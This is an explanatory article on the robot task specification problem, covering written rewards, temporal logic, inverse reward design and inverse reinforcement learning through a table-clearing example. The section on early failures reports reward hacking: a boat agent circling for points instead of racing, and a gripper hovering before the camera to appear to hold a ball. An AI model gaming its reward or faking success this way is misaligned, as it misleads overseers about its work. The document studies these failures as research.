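# Whether robots can be taught what humans mean by a task without constant supervision: the specification problem

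## What the specification problem is

The specification problem in robotics is the difficulty of expressing what a person wants done in a form a robot can learn from. People describe tasks in a few words and leave out most of the conditions. A robot needs something more definite, such as a score to maximize, examples to copy or judgments of its attempts. A person can fill the gaps by watching the robot and correcting each mistake, but then the robot saves little work. The open question is how much of a task a robot can learn without constant supervision.

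Suppose someone says "clear the table" after a family meal. The table holds dirty plates, some cutlery, a half-full glass and a jigsaw puzzle with about a third of its pieces in place. Nearly any guest would carry off the plates, leave the jigsaw alone, and either leave the glass or ask whose it is, though the request mentions none of this. A robot that sweeps everything into a tub has followed the request literally without doing what the person meant.

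Many of the language models controlling a household robot made this kind of mistake in tests described in *From Language to Action* (2026). When asked to put all the objects away into the shelf, they tried to shelve a large television. The test environment blocked the attempt, and every model tested did put away the mug, the box and the cube. Contest organisers can avoid the difficulty by interpreting the task for the robots beforehand. According to *Solving Service Robot Tasks* (2019), "Clean the Table", a task in the 2019 season of the RoboCup@Home competition, meant moving plates and small spoons into a dishwasher, so the robots didn't have to work out what belonged on the table.

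A *specification* defines what counts as doing the task, whether through a formula, a set of examples, an instruction or judgements of results. The *intended task* is what the person wants, including conditions nobody stated, such as leaving the jigsaw alone. An *objective*, or reward function, is a rule that gives a number to states, actions or whole attempts, and training adjusts the robot's behaviour to make that number large. A *proxy* is an objective that stands in for the intended task but may not match it, such as the number of objects removed from the table.

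A robot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Today the policy is usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt, including the observations and actions from start to end. Many current policies are *vision-language-action models*, which are first trained on images and text from the web and then trained on robot data to output movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as π(A | o), the probability of a short run of future actions A given an observation o. The observation combines camera images, the verbal instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints.

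That expression contains no objective. "Clear the table" is one input among several, and the network learns how to interpret it from the training data. For π0, a widely used model of this type, the data consisted of about 10,000 hours of people steering robots by remote control. The best proprietary systems can now clean homes that were not in their training data, so the request is realistic. But that ability doesn't settle what the robot should do with the jigsaw.

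### Where the problem comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared learning machines to magic in folk tales, which carries out commands literally, like the enchanted broom that keeps fetching water until the sorcerer's apprentice nearly drowns. He also described a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles that cannot be sold. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot stop in time need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually have.

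Someone who can watch a robot and stop it in time can get by with a loose statement of purpose. Supervision and precise specification can partly substitute for each other, so someone who supervises the robot less needs to specify the task more precisely.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named the supervision side of the problem "scalable oversight". Its example was an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. The robot could settle each case by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask every time, so it has to do the right thing on limited information. Amodei and colleagues distinguished this from the problem of a wrong objective, where even a perfect learner with unlimited data does harm. The half-full glass is like the cellphone, because somebody in the house can say at once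 whether the drink is finished, but the robot is limited in how often it may ask.

In *The Task Specification Problem*, a paper for the 2021 Conference on Robot Learning, Pulkit Agrawal (2022) argued that the main obstacle to a general robot, such as a robot butler, is how humans transfer their knowledge to robots, not the learning algorithms or the hardware. Agrawal called this conclusion counter-intuitive and did not prescribe a solution. The claim covers more than the specification problem, because showing a robot how to grip a plate also transfers knowledge but has little to do with what a person means by a word such as "clear".

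*Task identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a narrower version of the problem. It treats telling a machine its next task, and which outcomes fulfil it, as mainly a problem of communication. The entry also notes that a person who labels gloves to teach a machine "glove" may instead teach it "whatever my user labels a glove".

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

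In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind divided AI safety into problems of specification, robustness and assurance. Their post was the first on a research blog announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). They distinguished three kinds of specification. The *ideal specification* is what the designer has in mind. The *design specification* is what the designer actually builds in, such as a reward function. The *revealed specification* is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

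At the table, the ideal specification is roughly that the dishes go to the kitchen, things still in use stay, and nothing breaks. Suppose the designer instead gives the robot one point for every object it removes. Removing the jigsaw then earns as many points as removing a plate, or several hundred times as many if each piece counts. The design now differs from the ideal, and a better learner will only remove the jigsaw more reliably. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a robotic vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever.

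Now suppose the designer gets this right and trains the robot on recordings in which people always leave jigsaws alone, but the jigsaw happens to be at the far end of the table in every recording. The robot may then learn to leave alone whatever is at the far end. Its behaviour will match the design until someone does a jigsaw in the middle of the table, which will show that the revealed specification is different.

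Sources differ on how much the word "specification" covers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification as the concern that a system's behaviour should match its designer's intentions, which covers the whole gap between the ideal and revealed specifications. The scheme is also incomplete for home robots, because the designer and the person making the request are different people. A robot can clear a table exactly as its engineers intended and still not clear it the way the family wanted.

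### Not knowing the task and not managing it

Suppose the glass ends up broken on the floor. The policy may have wrongly selected it as something to clear and then lost its grip, or it may have correctly selected a plate and knocked the glass over on the way. An observer who sees only the broken glass cannot tell which happened. A better specification helps in the first case but not in the second, where the fault was in the arm's movement.

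Several experiments from 2026 try to separate the two. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) tested two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks outside their fine-tuning set, and one annotator sorted the instructions they failed by type of error. Misunderstanding the task accounted for 47% of one model's failed instructions and 50% of the other's. In another 23% and 22%, the robot reached the right target but moved too far or pushed too weakly. Most of the rest were perception errors, such as taking a can when the instruction named the milk, and in a few cases the robot abandoned its plan halfway.

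*APT* (2026) found a more lopsided pattern in a test that chained tasks together. π0.5 failed all 20 trials, each time because of a language error. In 12 trials it did the wrong subtask or switched subtasks at the wrong moment, and in the other 8 it chose the right subtask but got its target wrong.

So failures to understand the task can outnumber failures of skill, which supports Agrawal's view. But the misunderstandings that Kwon and colleagues counted were simpler than failing to guess an unstated wish about a jigsaw. When told to take "the middle bowl", the robot took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle one in the row on the table.

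The opposite failure shows up when a general language model controls the robot. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose every movement target on 42 simulated tasks, with no robot-specific training. The model succeeded in 22.48% of trials on average and ranked above all 40 public robot policies on the benchmark. It succeeded 40% of the time at stacking blocks to a verbal description, compared with 2.7% for the best of those policies. In a game task, Zhang and colleagues recorded the model selecting the correct tile, the one that matched the opponent's play, but it completed the task in none of 50 trials. The best trained policy completed it in 90%.

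Here the robot interprets the task correctly but cannot carry it out, although Zhang and colleagues could not say whether the model lacked physical knowledge or was limited by its cameras and controls. Astra also had an advantage in specification, because its prompt included a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the other policies did not receive.

A test that requires little physical skill can separate the two failures more cleanly. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts robots in simulated homes with a description of the situation and the user but no list of tasks. The robot only has to touch the objects that need attention, within a limited number of contacts, and its score is the share of the right objects it touches. Vision-language-action models can manipulate objects, but they struggle with this test when working alone. Even this benchmark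 settles some of the meaning in advance, because its waste-selection test supplies the rules for classifying rubbish.

A robot can also complete a task without having understood the instruction. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions attached to recorded robot tasks and measured how the predicted actions of two leading models changed. Both models' predictions changed greatly when the instruction was missing or its directions were reversed, such as "left" for "right", but comparatively little when it named an object that was not in the scene. The study measured predicted actions on recordings, not finished tasks, but it suggests that a robot that removes the plates on request might have removed them after a quite different request.

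### Six ways to convey a task, and one formula

People can tell a robot what they want in several ways, and each takes a different kind of work. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that a robot can interpret all of them as choices the person made over other available options. The table below applies this to the six main ways. The closest item to an outcome label in the paper's own list is reward and punishment.

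| Way of conveying the task | What the person chooses | What else the person could have chosen | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written objective | A rule that scores attempts | Other rules | Expert time to write, test and repair the rule |
| Demonstration | A trajectory, performed directly or by steering the robot | Any other way of acting in that scene | Doing the task, often many times, and resetting the scene |
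| Correction | A change to what the robot is doing | Other changes | Watching closely enough to step in at the right moment |
| Comparison | The better of two attempts | The other attempt | Viewing both and picking one |
| Instruction | A sentence | Other sentences | Finding the words and checking the result |
| Outcome label | "Success" or "failure" for a finished attempt | The opposite verdict | Inspecting the result, and often resetting the scene |

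To learn from a choice, the robot needs a model of how people choose. The usual one treats the person as *noisily rational*: good options are more likely than bad ones, but mistakes happen. In symbols,

P(choice | objective) = exp(β × value of the choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options.

The value is the number that the objective gives to an option. The parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round, so that the robot can reason from the choice back to the objective:

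P(objective | choice) is proportional to P(choice | objective) × P(objective),

where P(objective) is the robot's belief before it saw the choice.

The table below gives a small example, with invented numbers and β = 1. Suppose the robot considers two objectives equally likely, clearing everything ("bare table") or clearing the dishes and leaving the jigsaw ("dishes only"). A person demonstrates the task by carrying away the plates and leaving the jigsaw.

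| Objective | Value of leaving the jigsaw | Value of removing it | Probability that the person leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare table | 1 | 2 | e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e²) = 0.27 |
| Dishes only | 2 | 0 | e² ÷ (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 |

The robot's belief in "dishes only" rises from 0.5 to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. A second demonstration of the same kind raises it to 0.91. If the robot assumes the person is more reliable, with β = 3, one demonstration raises it to 0.95. At β = 0, the belief stays at 0.5 no matter how many demonstrations follow.

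The same arithmetic shows where the inference can fail. If no jigsaw lay on the table during the demonstration, each option has the same value under both objectives, and the robot learns nothing about jigsaws however many plates it sees cleared. The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. The puzzle might sit on a board too large for one person to lift, in which case the person did not choose to leave it. Jeon and colleagues note this risk wherever the robot has to guess what the alternatives were. An objective that the robot never considered, such as letting the glass stay until its owner leaves the room, starts with probability zero and remains there whatever anyone does.

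The formula can't be applied directly to some choices, because a sentence or the press of a button has no value in itself. Jeon and colleagues therefore link each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. Switching the robot off stands for its movement so far followed by standing still, which the person evidently preferred to whatever the robot was about to do. A written objective stands for the behaviour it would produce in a robot that optimised it. On this reading, even an objective written by an engineer is only evidence about the intended task, and the robot may weigh it against other evidence.

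### Three senses of constant supervision

All these methods require human attention, which is the time people spend demonstrating, correcting, judging, answering, resetting and watching. "Constant supervision" has at least three senses, and whether these methods require it depends on when the robot needs that attention.

One kind of supervision happens while somebody teaches the task. It can take a lot of work, but it ends, and many users can benefit from it. Every later user of π0 benefited from the 10,000 hours of training data behind the model. A single skill can require far less supervision. Kadam and Parsa cite a method called ACT that learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations.

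Another is supervision while the robot performs the task. *Hi Robot* (2025) describes a robot clearing a table, putting dishes in one bin and rubbish in another. When the user says "that's not trash", the robot puts the bowl back down. This is convenient, but it works only when the user is watching and the robot can undo the mistake. The robot can't recover a drink it has poured away, for example.

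The last kind of supervision is needed whenever circumstances or wishes change. Kwon and colleagues moved the base of a real robot arm, and in each of two conditions it picked up and placed a familiar object in only 10 of 30 trials. A person watched a failure and wrote a one-sentence correction, such as an instruction to move down more between the first and second seconds. Writing it took 40 to 80 seconds. Software replayed the correction on the following trials, and success rose to 30 of 30, so nobody had to step in during each attempt. But the correction didn't change the policy itself, and each new shift or task needs another one.

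A method can reduce one kind of supervision without reducing the others. For example, an instruction takes seconds to give, but if the robot might misread it, someone has to stay in the room. Changes in what people want are particularly difficult because a camera may not be able to detect them. When a family gives up on a jigsaw and wants it back in its box, the table looks the same as it did the day before.

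## Why a task cannot simply be written down as an objective

An engineer who wants a robot to clear the family's table could write a reward function in a few lines of code. But a reward function that looks sensible can still give its highest score to something nobody wants.

Suppose the table holds four plates, six pieces of cutlery, the half-full glass and the jigsaw. The engineer awards 10 points for each dish off the table at the end, including the glass, and subtracts 1 point for every ten seconds the robot takes. The table below shows the scores of four behaviours, with invented timings, under this reward and two repaired versions.

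| What the robot does | Time | First reward | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the plates and cutlery to the kitchen, leaves the glass and jigsaw | 300 s | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Carries the plates, cutlery and glass to the kitchen, leaves the jigsaw | 320 s | 78 | 78 | **78** |
| Slides all the dishes across the jigsaw into a stack, then carries the stack to the kitchen | 120 s | 98 | **98** | −2 |
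| Sweeps everything onto the floor | 10 s | **109** | −251 | −351 |

The engineer tries three rewards, and none gives the highest score to what the family wanted. Under the first, sweeping everything onto the floor scores highest by a wide margin. So the engineer gives points only for dishes that reach the kitchen and takes off 50 for each one broken. Sweeping now scores badly because it breaks four plates and the glass, but the highest-scoring behaviour is to drag the dishes straight through the jigsaw, which saves time. When the engineer also takes off 100 points for disturbing the jigsaw, the highest-scoring behaviour becomes taking away somebody's drink.

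The engineer could then penalise removing any glass with liquid in it, but the robot would leave behind every glass with a mouthful of flat lemonade. Whether a drink is finished depends on the person drinking it, so it can't be determined by a rule about liquid levels.

### Three early failures

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described the same pattern in an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing and catching fire, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

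In 2017 Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to stack a red brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, and the arm learned to raise the underside by turning the brick upside down. The same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues used people's judgements of short videos to train a simulated gripper to grasp a ball. The gripper learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Although nobody had written this objective by hand, it still rewarded the gripper for looking as if it held the ball, which was only a proxy for holding it.

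These failures did no harm, and people watching could see them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) observes that most published examples of such "reward hacking" are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But someone has to notice each failure first. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2023 survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

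### The general argument

The argument behind these cases has three premises. Any finite specification doesn't cover some situations. Optimisation finds whatever scores highest, whether or not anyone foresaw it. The things a specification leaves out usually compete with the things it rewards. If all three are true, a robot that optimises hard enough will tend to sacrifice whatever its designer didn't mention.

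Economists have long accepted that a contract can't cover everything, partly because some relevant information arrives only after the parties sign. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes the same argument about rewards and concludes that researchers should design systems on the assumption that their objectives will always be somewhat wrong. Still, a short rule such as "break nothing" can cover a great deal, including vases the engineer never thought of.

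Marklund and colleagues try to measure how much a designer would have to specify. They consider a very capable robot with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, and ask how much information about the designer's wishes the objective must contain to avoid disaster. Their lower bound has the form

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D.

Here D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one acceptable outcome, and p is the average chance, across the environments a capable robot might face, that it could bring about the outcome that is most achievable overall. When p is tiny, the designer in effect has to list a huge number of acceptable outcomes so that at least one is possible in any environment. If D were 20 bits and p one in a million, the objective would need at least 20 million bits.

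The bound relies on the strong assumption that a robot learns nothing about how much a person values other outcomes from knowing how much they value one. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that the person values equally. They argue that the bound stays large if the outcomes in a group are about equally hard to reach and are either all possible or all impossible. The bound seems unlikely to stay large in a kitchen. "The dishes are by the sink and nothing else has moved" covers an enormous group of outcomes, and a capable robot could reach one of them in almost any home. If people value those outcomes about equally, p is close to 1 and the bound is small.

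The second premise, optimisation, holds for a robot that searches widely for the highest score. It is much weaker for a policy that copies people or whose training stops early. A robot too clumsy to discover that it could slide plates through the jigsaw would have behaved acceptably under the reward as it stood after the first repair. Marklund and colleagues give the extreme case of a humanoid controlled by an untrained network, which is useless but harmless because it falls over and lies there.

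A more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' law, shows that under a mild condition, however little information the designer supplies, there is some objective and some limited amount of optimisation that together do better than no optimisation at all. The theorem doesn't give the right amount, but it does mean that a reward that worked with one learner may fail with a better one, even if the reward stays the same.

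**Sacrifice.** *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states the third premise precisely. It describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about, such as clean dishes, free time and an intact jigsaw. More of each is better, but a shared limit prevents the person from having everything. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a robot's objective mentions only some of the attributes a person cares about, and its optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute and raise its score, so it would not yet have settled. A second theorem gives conditions under which any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's overall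 utility below any chosen level. Roughly, extreme trade-offs must stop being worthwhile to the person, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough.

A version of their own example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose utility is the sum of four attributes, none of which can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has every attribute at 5, for a total of 20. A robot that optimises only two of them pushes those to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. This leaves someone who started at 20 worse off, but someone who started with 1, 1, 5 and 5, a total of 12, better off. Incomplete objectives do most damage where things can get very bad, so a robot that might leave a gas hob on is a greater risk than one that might spoil a jigsaw.

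The assumption of a shared limit is also a simplification, because a robot clearing a table gains nothing by damaging the pictures on the wall, even if its reward doesn't mention them. The danger is mainly to things that are in the robot's way or take time to protect.

### Safe defaults and narrow settings

A robot could leave alone everything its objective doesn't include. This works in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because, with a suitably chosen objective, any gain in the robot's score is also a gain for the person. The robot would then spare the jigsaw. However, it would have to know what counts as leaving things alone across a large and unknown set of attributes. It would also leave the crumbs and dirty napkins if nobody had included them in the objective.

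Their other remedy is to let the person replace the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most then. They can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. In practice this brings back supervision, because the person has to keep checking the results.

The best objection to this argument is that written specifications can work in narrow settings. A dishwasher follows one without supervision because its makers have excluded nearly everything that could go wrong. Engineers can do much the same for a robot in a fenced factory cell, but not for one in a family dining room.

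### Tasks that no ordinary reward can express

Even a designer who foresees every case may be unable to write a suitable reward. Reinforcement learning normally uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks have no such reward. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state records only the robot's position. Always going north is acceptable, and so is always going east, south or west, but no Markov reward makes exactly those four policies the best.

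For example, a robot puts cutlery away in two drawers, and the family doesn't mind which drawer holds which kind as long as forks and knives aren't mixed. Suppose the reward depends only on the item in the robot's hand and the drawer it chooses. Let F₁ be the reward for putting a fork in drawer 1, K₂ the reward for putting a knife in drawer 2, and so on.

| Policy | Reward for one fork and one knife | Acceptable? |
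|---|---|---|
| Forks in 1, knives in 2 | F₁ + K₂ | Yes |
| Forks in 2, knives in 1 | F₂ + K₁ | Yes |
| Everything in 1 | F₁ + K₁ | No |
| Everything in 2 | F₂ + K₂ | No |

The rewards for the two acceptable policies add up to F₁ + F₂ + K₁ + K₂, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, both unacceptable policies must earn it too.

The engineer can work around this by adding memory to the state, such as a record of which drawer already holds forks. But somebody has to realise the task needs it. A reward that depends on the whole history is also hard to learn because there are so many possible histories.

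Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires a finite environment that the designer knows exactly. A home robot's designer doesn't know which homes the robot will enter, and a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to three other classes of task, including risk-sensitive ones, where the spread of results matters as well as the average.

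### Temporal logic

Engineers can instead state a task in temporal logic, a language that computer scientists use to describe how a system should behave over time. Its most common form in robotics, linear temporal logic, adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". A formula is true or false of an entire trajectory, so nobody has to put a price on each plate. The University of Pennsylvania's *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* project gives the example of a cooking robot that should always avoid spilling and eventually have cooked the pasta. For the table, an engineer might write:

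always (no dish breaks) and always (the jigsaw stays put) and eventually (every plate is in the kitchen).

The cutlery task is easy to state in this language: either forks always go in drawer 1 and knives in drawer 2, or always the reverse. The order of the operators matters. A table that is "eventually always" clear reaches a point after which it stays clear, whereas one that is "always eventually" clear may fill up again, but the robot will always clear it again, which is what a family that keeps eating there needs.

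If a designer writes the task as a logical formula with no clause protecting a jigsaw, a robot can satisfy the formula while destroying the jigsaw. A plain true-or-false formula also gives no guidance when it can't be satisfied, for instance when the robot must drop either a plate or a fork. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explores a constraint-based middle course, in which the designer sets limits on unwanted behaviour instead of tuning penalties by hand. Roy concludes that reward specification has no universal solution and that designers have to choose tools to suit each application.

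Someone also has to connect words such as "spill" to something the robot can detect. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane, 2025) compares three kinds of formula, which describe either the true state of the world, the robot's record of actions and observations, or the set of states the robot considers possible. It shows that some tasks can be expressed with one kind but not with another.

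In one example, a robot without sensors starts somewhere in a corridor of ten cells and has to visit cell 1, the leftmost. The task is easy to state in terms of positions. Suppose the robot keeps alternating between one step right and one step left. It has already succeeded if it started in cell 1, but it will never succeed if it started in cell 2. Its record of actions is the same in both cases, so no formula about that record can express the task.

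Conversely, a formula about observations can easily express some tasks that a formula about positions can't. For example, a robot might be asked to obtain a negative reading from a sensor that reports its distance from the wall but sometimes gets the sign wrong. The half-full glass is like the corridor without sensors. "Remove the glass once its owner has finished" describes the task in terms of the world, but if the finished and unfinished cases look the same to the robot, a formula about its observations can't distinguish them.

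### Treating a written reward as evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the robot takes the written reward as final. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot should treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. If an engineer tested only in rooms without jigsaws, the lack of a jigsaw penalty gives the robot no evidence about how the engineer wants it to treat jigsaws.

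They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

The probability of a written reward, given the true objective and the test setting, is proportional to exp(β × the expected true value of the robot's behavior in that setting when it follows the written reward).

As in the noisily rational model, β measures how reliable the person is, in this case at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each candidate objective is the true one.

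Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the family caring about the jigsaw and not caring. Clearing the table by the direct route, through the jigsaw, scores 10 points, and going round it scores 9. If the family cares, disturbing the jigsaw subtracts 20 points, so the direct route scores −10. The engineer could have written a reward with or without a jigsaw penalty, and wrote one without. The calculation below uses β = 0.3.

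| Test room | Chance of writing no penalty if the family cares | Chance if it doesn't care | Robot's belief that the family cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jigsaw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jigsaw on the table | 0.003 | 0.574 | 0.006 |

In a room without a jigsaw, both rewards produce the same behaviour, so the robot learns nothing from the engineer's choice and its belief stays at 0.5. At home, the direct route is worth 0 on average and going round is worth 9, so the robot goes round. If the engineer had tested with a jigsaw on the table and still left out the penalty, the direct route would be worth about 9.9 on average and the robot would take it. A robot that followed the written reward literally would take the direct route in either case.

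Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot still more cautious by having it plan for the worst of the objectives it considered plausible. They tested it on simulated maps that contained lava, though the designer had planned only for grass and dirt. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a direct indicator for each type of terrain, and it also did well with only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that knew only the familiar terrains. A robot that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because the range of plausible objectives was harder to work out from terrain that the classifier had already sorted.

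A robot using this method avoids whatever its designer didn't consider, including good surprises such as a pot of gold, and a home is full of things no designer considered. The robot also needs to know where the designer tested the reward, and its candidate objectives have to include one close to the true objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that follow-up questions to the designer would be essential.

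### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. In *Eureka*, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a short task description. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, and software trained a policy on each and scored the results. GPT-4 then received a summary of how each component of the best reward had behaved during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search ran for five rounds. Across 29 simulated tasks, the resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83%, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. A simulated hand trained in stages also learned to spin a pen.

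But Eureka needs a *fitness function*, a separate measure that scores each trained policy on the actual task. In these experiments the benchmarks supplied it, often as a simple test of success. People had therefore defined success before GPT-4 designed rewards to teach the skill. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) identifies this reliance on a supplied measure as a serious limitation, since Eureka cannot define good performance itself.

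A language model might add a penalty for wrecking the jigsaw without being asked, because its training data reflects that people dislike having their puzzles wrecked. But the search keeps whichever reward leads to the highest fitness. If the fitness function counts only dishes and time, the search will tend to discard the penalty because it slows the robot down.

Later systems mostly improve the search. *EvoNav* (2026) has a language model write navigation rewards as code and refine them in three stages, first using correlation scores and later training results. *R^2E* (2026) divides the work among specialised roles and outperforms earlier methods on 14 simulated tasks. HARBOR, described in *Embodied First Exam* (2026), automates more of the process by having a team of agents set up the simulations, design the rewards and tune the training.

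The main argument of *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of robot programs written by AI, is that checking rewards becomes the bottleneck as writing them gets easier. The tests can be faulty. In one analysis the review cites, about a quarter of an agent's failed attempts involved a success condition that the instruction omitted or contradicted. Automatic judges make mistakes too. The best of 13 vision-language detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at judging manipulation attempts, where guessing would score 0.5.

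*ENPIRE* (2026) shows how much people can reduce their supervision once a good check for success exists. Coding agents first build the routines that reset the scene, enforce safety limits and verify success, and people assess these routines until they work. The agents then improve the robot's policy through real trials, using the routines for feedback. According to *Embodied First Exam*, the resulting policies reach 99% success on dexterous tasks such as organising a box of pins. People do their part once for each task, and all later robots and training runs benefit from it. This approach suits the pin task because people can agree in advance what a finished box looks like. For the dinner table, they would first have to decide how the check should treat the half-full glass.

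## Inferring the objective from demonstrations

Nearly everyone can clear a table, but few people could write a reward function for it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the objective from a demonstrator's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with an objective and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally.

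A robot could copy a demonstrator's movements or infer the reward behind them. Ng and Russell preferred to infer the reward because it is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior", as quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A recording of someone carrying four plates from one table is little help at a table with six plates in other places, but the goal of getting the plates to the kitchen without breaking anything applies to both.

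Suppose the robot considers three objectives for the half-full glass equally likely. One evening it watches someone clear the table but leave the glass while its owner is still sitting there. On another evening, the owner has gone to bed and the person takes the glass away. In the table below, each objective gives 2 points to the action it favours and 0 to the other, and the person is noisily rational with β = 1. The results are rounded.

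| Objective | Chance of leaving the glass, owner at the table | Belief after the first evening | Chance of taking the glass, owner in bed | Belief after both evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take every glass | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Leave any glass with liquid in it | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Leave any glass its owner is still using | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

One demonstration makes "take every glass" unlikely, but it can't distinguish between the other two objectives, because both lead to the same action when the owner is at the table. The second evening distinguishes between them because they lead to different actions in that situation.

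### What behaviour leaves open

A real learner has to consider far more than three objectives, and many of them will fit the demonstrations. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for this problem, in which a large set of rewards makes the observed behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing a reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This selects one reward, but the behaviour doesn't show that it is the person's own objective.

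The zero reward fits any behavior because an optimal demonstrator may do anything when all the options are equal. Most later work instead assumes noisy rationality, which rules out the zero reward. Someone who valued nothing would take the glass about half the time, so a person who leaves it every evening must value something.

Noisy rationality still leaves another ambiguity, called *potential shaping*. It changes a reward as follows:

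new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Φ can be any function that gives a number to each state, as long as it gives zero to states where the task has ended. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose Φ is 5 while the person is holding a plate and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1, so there is no discounting. Picking up a plate earns 5 extra points, and putting it down anywhere loses 5. These points add up to zero whatever the person does with the plate, so the best way to clear the table doesn't change. Someone watching therefore can't tell whether the person enjoys picking up plates and dislikes putting them down.

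The same cancellation happens with any Φ. Over a whole trajectory, each state's Φ is added once and subtracted once, except the starting state's, which no later choice can affect. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to such a potential. The result assumes that the robot has unlimited demonstrations from a noisily rational expert and knows the environment and discount factor exactly.

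### Separating goals from mistakes

These results assume that the robot knows how people turn their goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which converts the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. The robot sees only the policy. They consider the easiest case for the robot, in which it knows the policy perfectly and has nothing more to learn by watching.

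Any reward is provably compatible with any policy, because for every policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward. For example, three different explanations could fit a person who leaves a jigsaw alone every evening.

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| The jigsaw kept safe | Competently |
| The jigsaw destroyed | By always choosing the worst action for the goal |
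| Nothing | By habit, whatever the goal |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last two, far-fetched as they seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the habit explanation contains almost nothing else, so it is close to the shortest possible. The explanation in which the person wants the jigsaw destroyed is about as simple as the sensible one, because a program can turn one into the other by reversing both the planner and the reward.

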